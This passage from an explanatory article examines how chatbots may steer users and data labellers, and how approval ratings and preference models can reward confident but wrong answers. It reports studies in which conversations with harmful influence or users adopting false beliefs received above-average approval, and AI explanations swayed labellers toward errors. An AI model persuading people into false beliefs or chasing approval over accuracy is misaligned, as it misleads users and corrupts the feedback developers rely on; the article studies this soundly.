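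The second phrase sounds like the user followed the AI despite doubts, but someone who regrets a message may not have doubted it before sending it, since a partner's bad reaction can change how they remember the decision. Better evidence would be an objection earlier in the same conversation, such as "this doesn't sound like me", followed by a report that the user sent the text anyway. The 0.018% figure probably also underestimates harmful actions, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell the chatbot.

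### Approval as a training signal

Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots, so approving a doubted answer can affect later users as well. In a common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which one people will choose. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. In the usual version, the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ of two answers satisfy

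$P(\text{raters choose A}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$

Suppose answer A is confident but wrong and answer B is hesitant but right. Of 100 raters, 50 miss the error in A and choose it. The other 50 suspect the error, but 20 of them choose A anyway because it sounds authoritative. A wins 70 to 30, and the preference model learns to score it higher by $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$. If everyone who suspected the error had chosen B, the answers would have tied and received equal scores. In this example, the learned preference for the wrong answer comes entirely from the 20 raters who chose A despite their doubts, but the recorded choices would look the same if all 70 had been convinced.

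Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harmful influence received above-average approval, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average when users had acted against their values, presumably because many of them had already expressed regret. Users can therefore penalise harmful advice in their ratings if its consequences become clear in time, but most rate a conversation before they know how the advice turned out.

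The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite harmful influence, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best. The preference model's choices neither greatly increased nor greatly reduced the share of replies with potential for such influence.

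AI can also influence the people who label training data. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants classified news articles and then saw an AI's label with an explanation. When the AI's label completely contradicted the reference labels, the share of participants who matched the reference fell from 26% to 18%. A developer who trained a model on the final labels would treat some of the AI's errors as human judgments. Participants' average confidence rose after they saw the AI's labels, which suggests that many were persuaded rather than simply giving in.

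These studies provide little evidence on how often raters approve answers they doubt, or how much those approvals change a model, because confidence is only an indirect sign of doubt and a thumbs up doesn't indicate it. Developers could find out by asking raters which answer they prefer and, separately, how likely it is to contain an error. Before using the ratings for training, they could send the preferred but doubted answers to someone with the time and expertise to check them.
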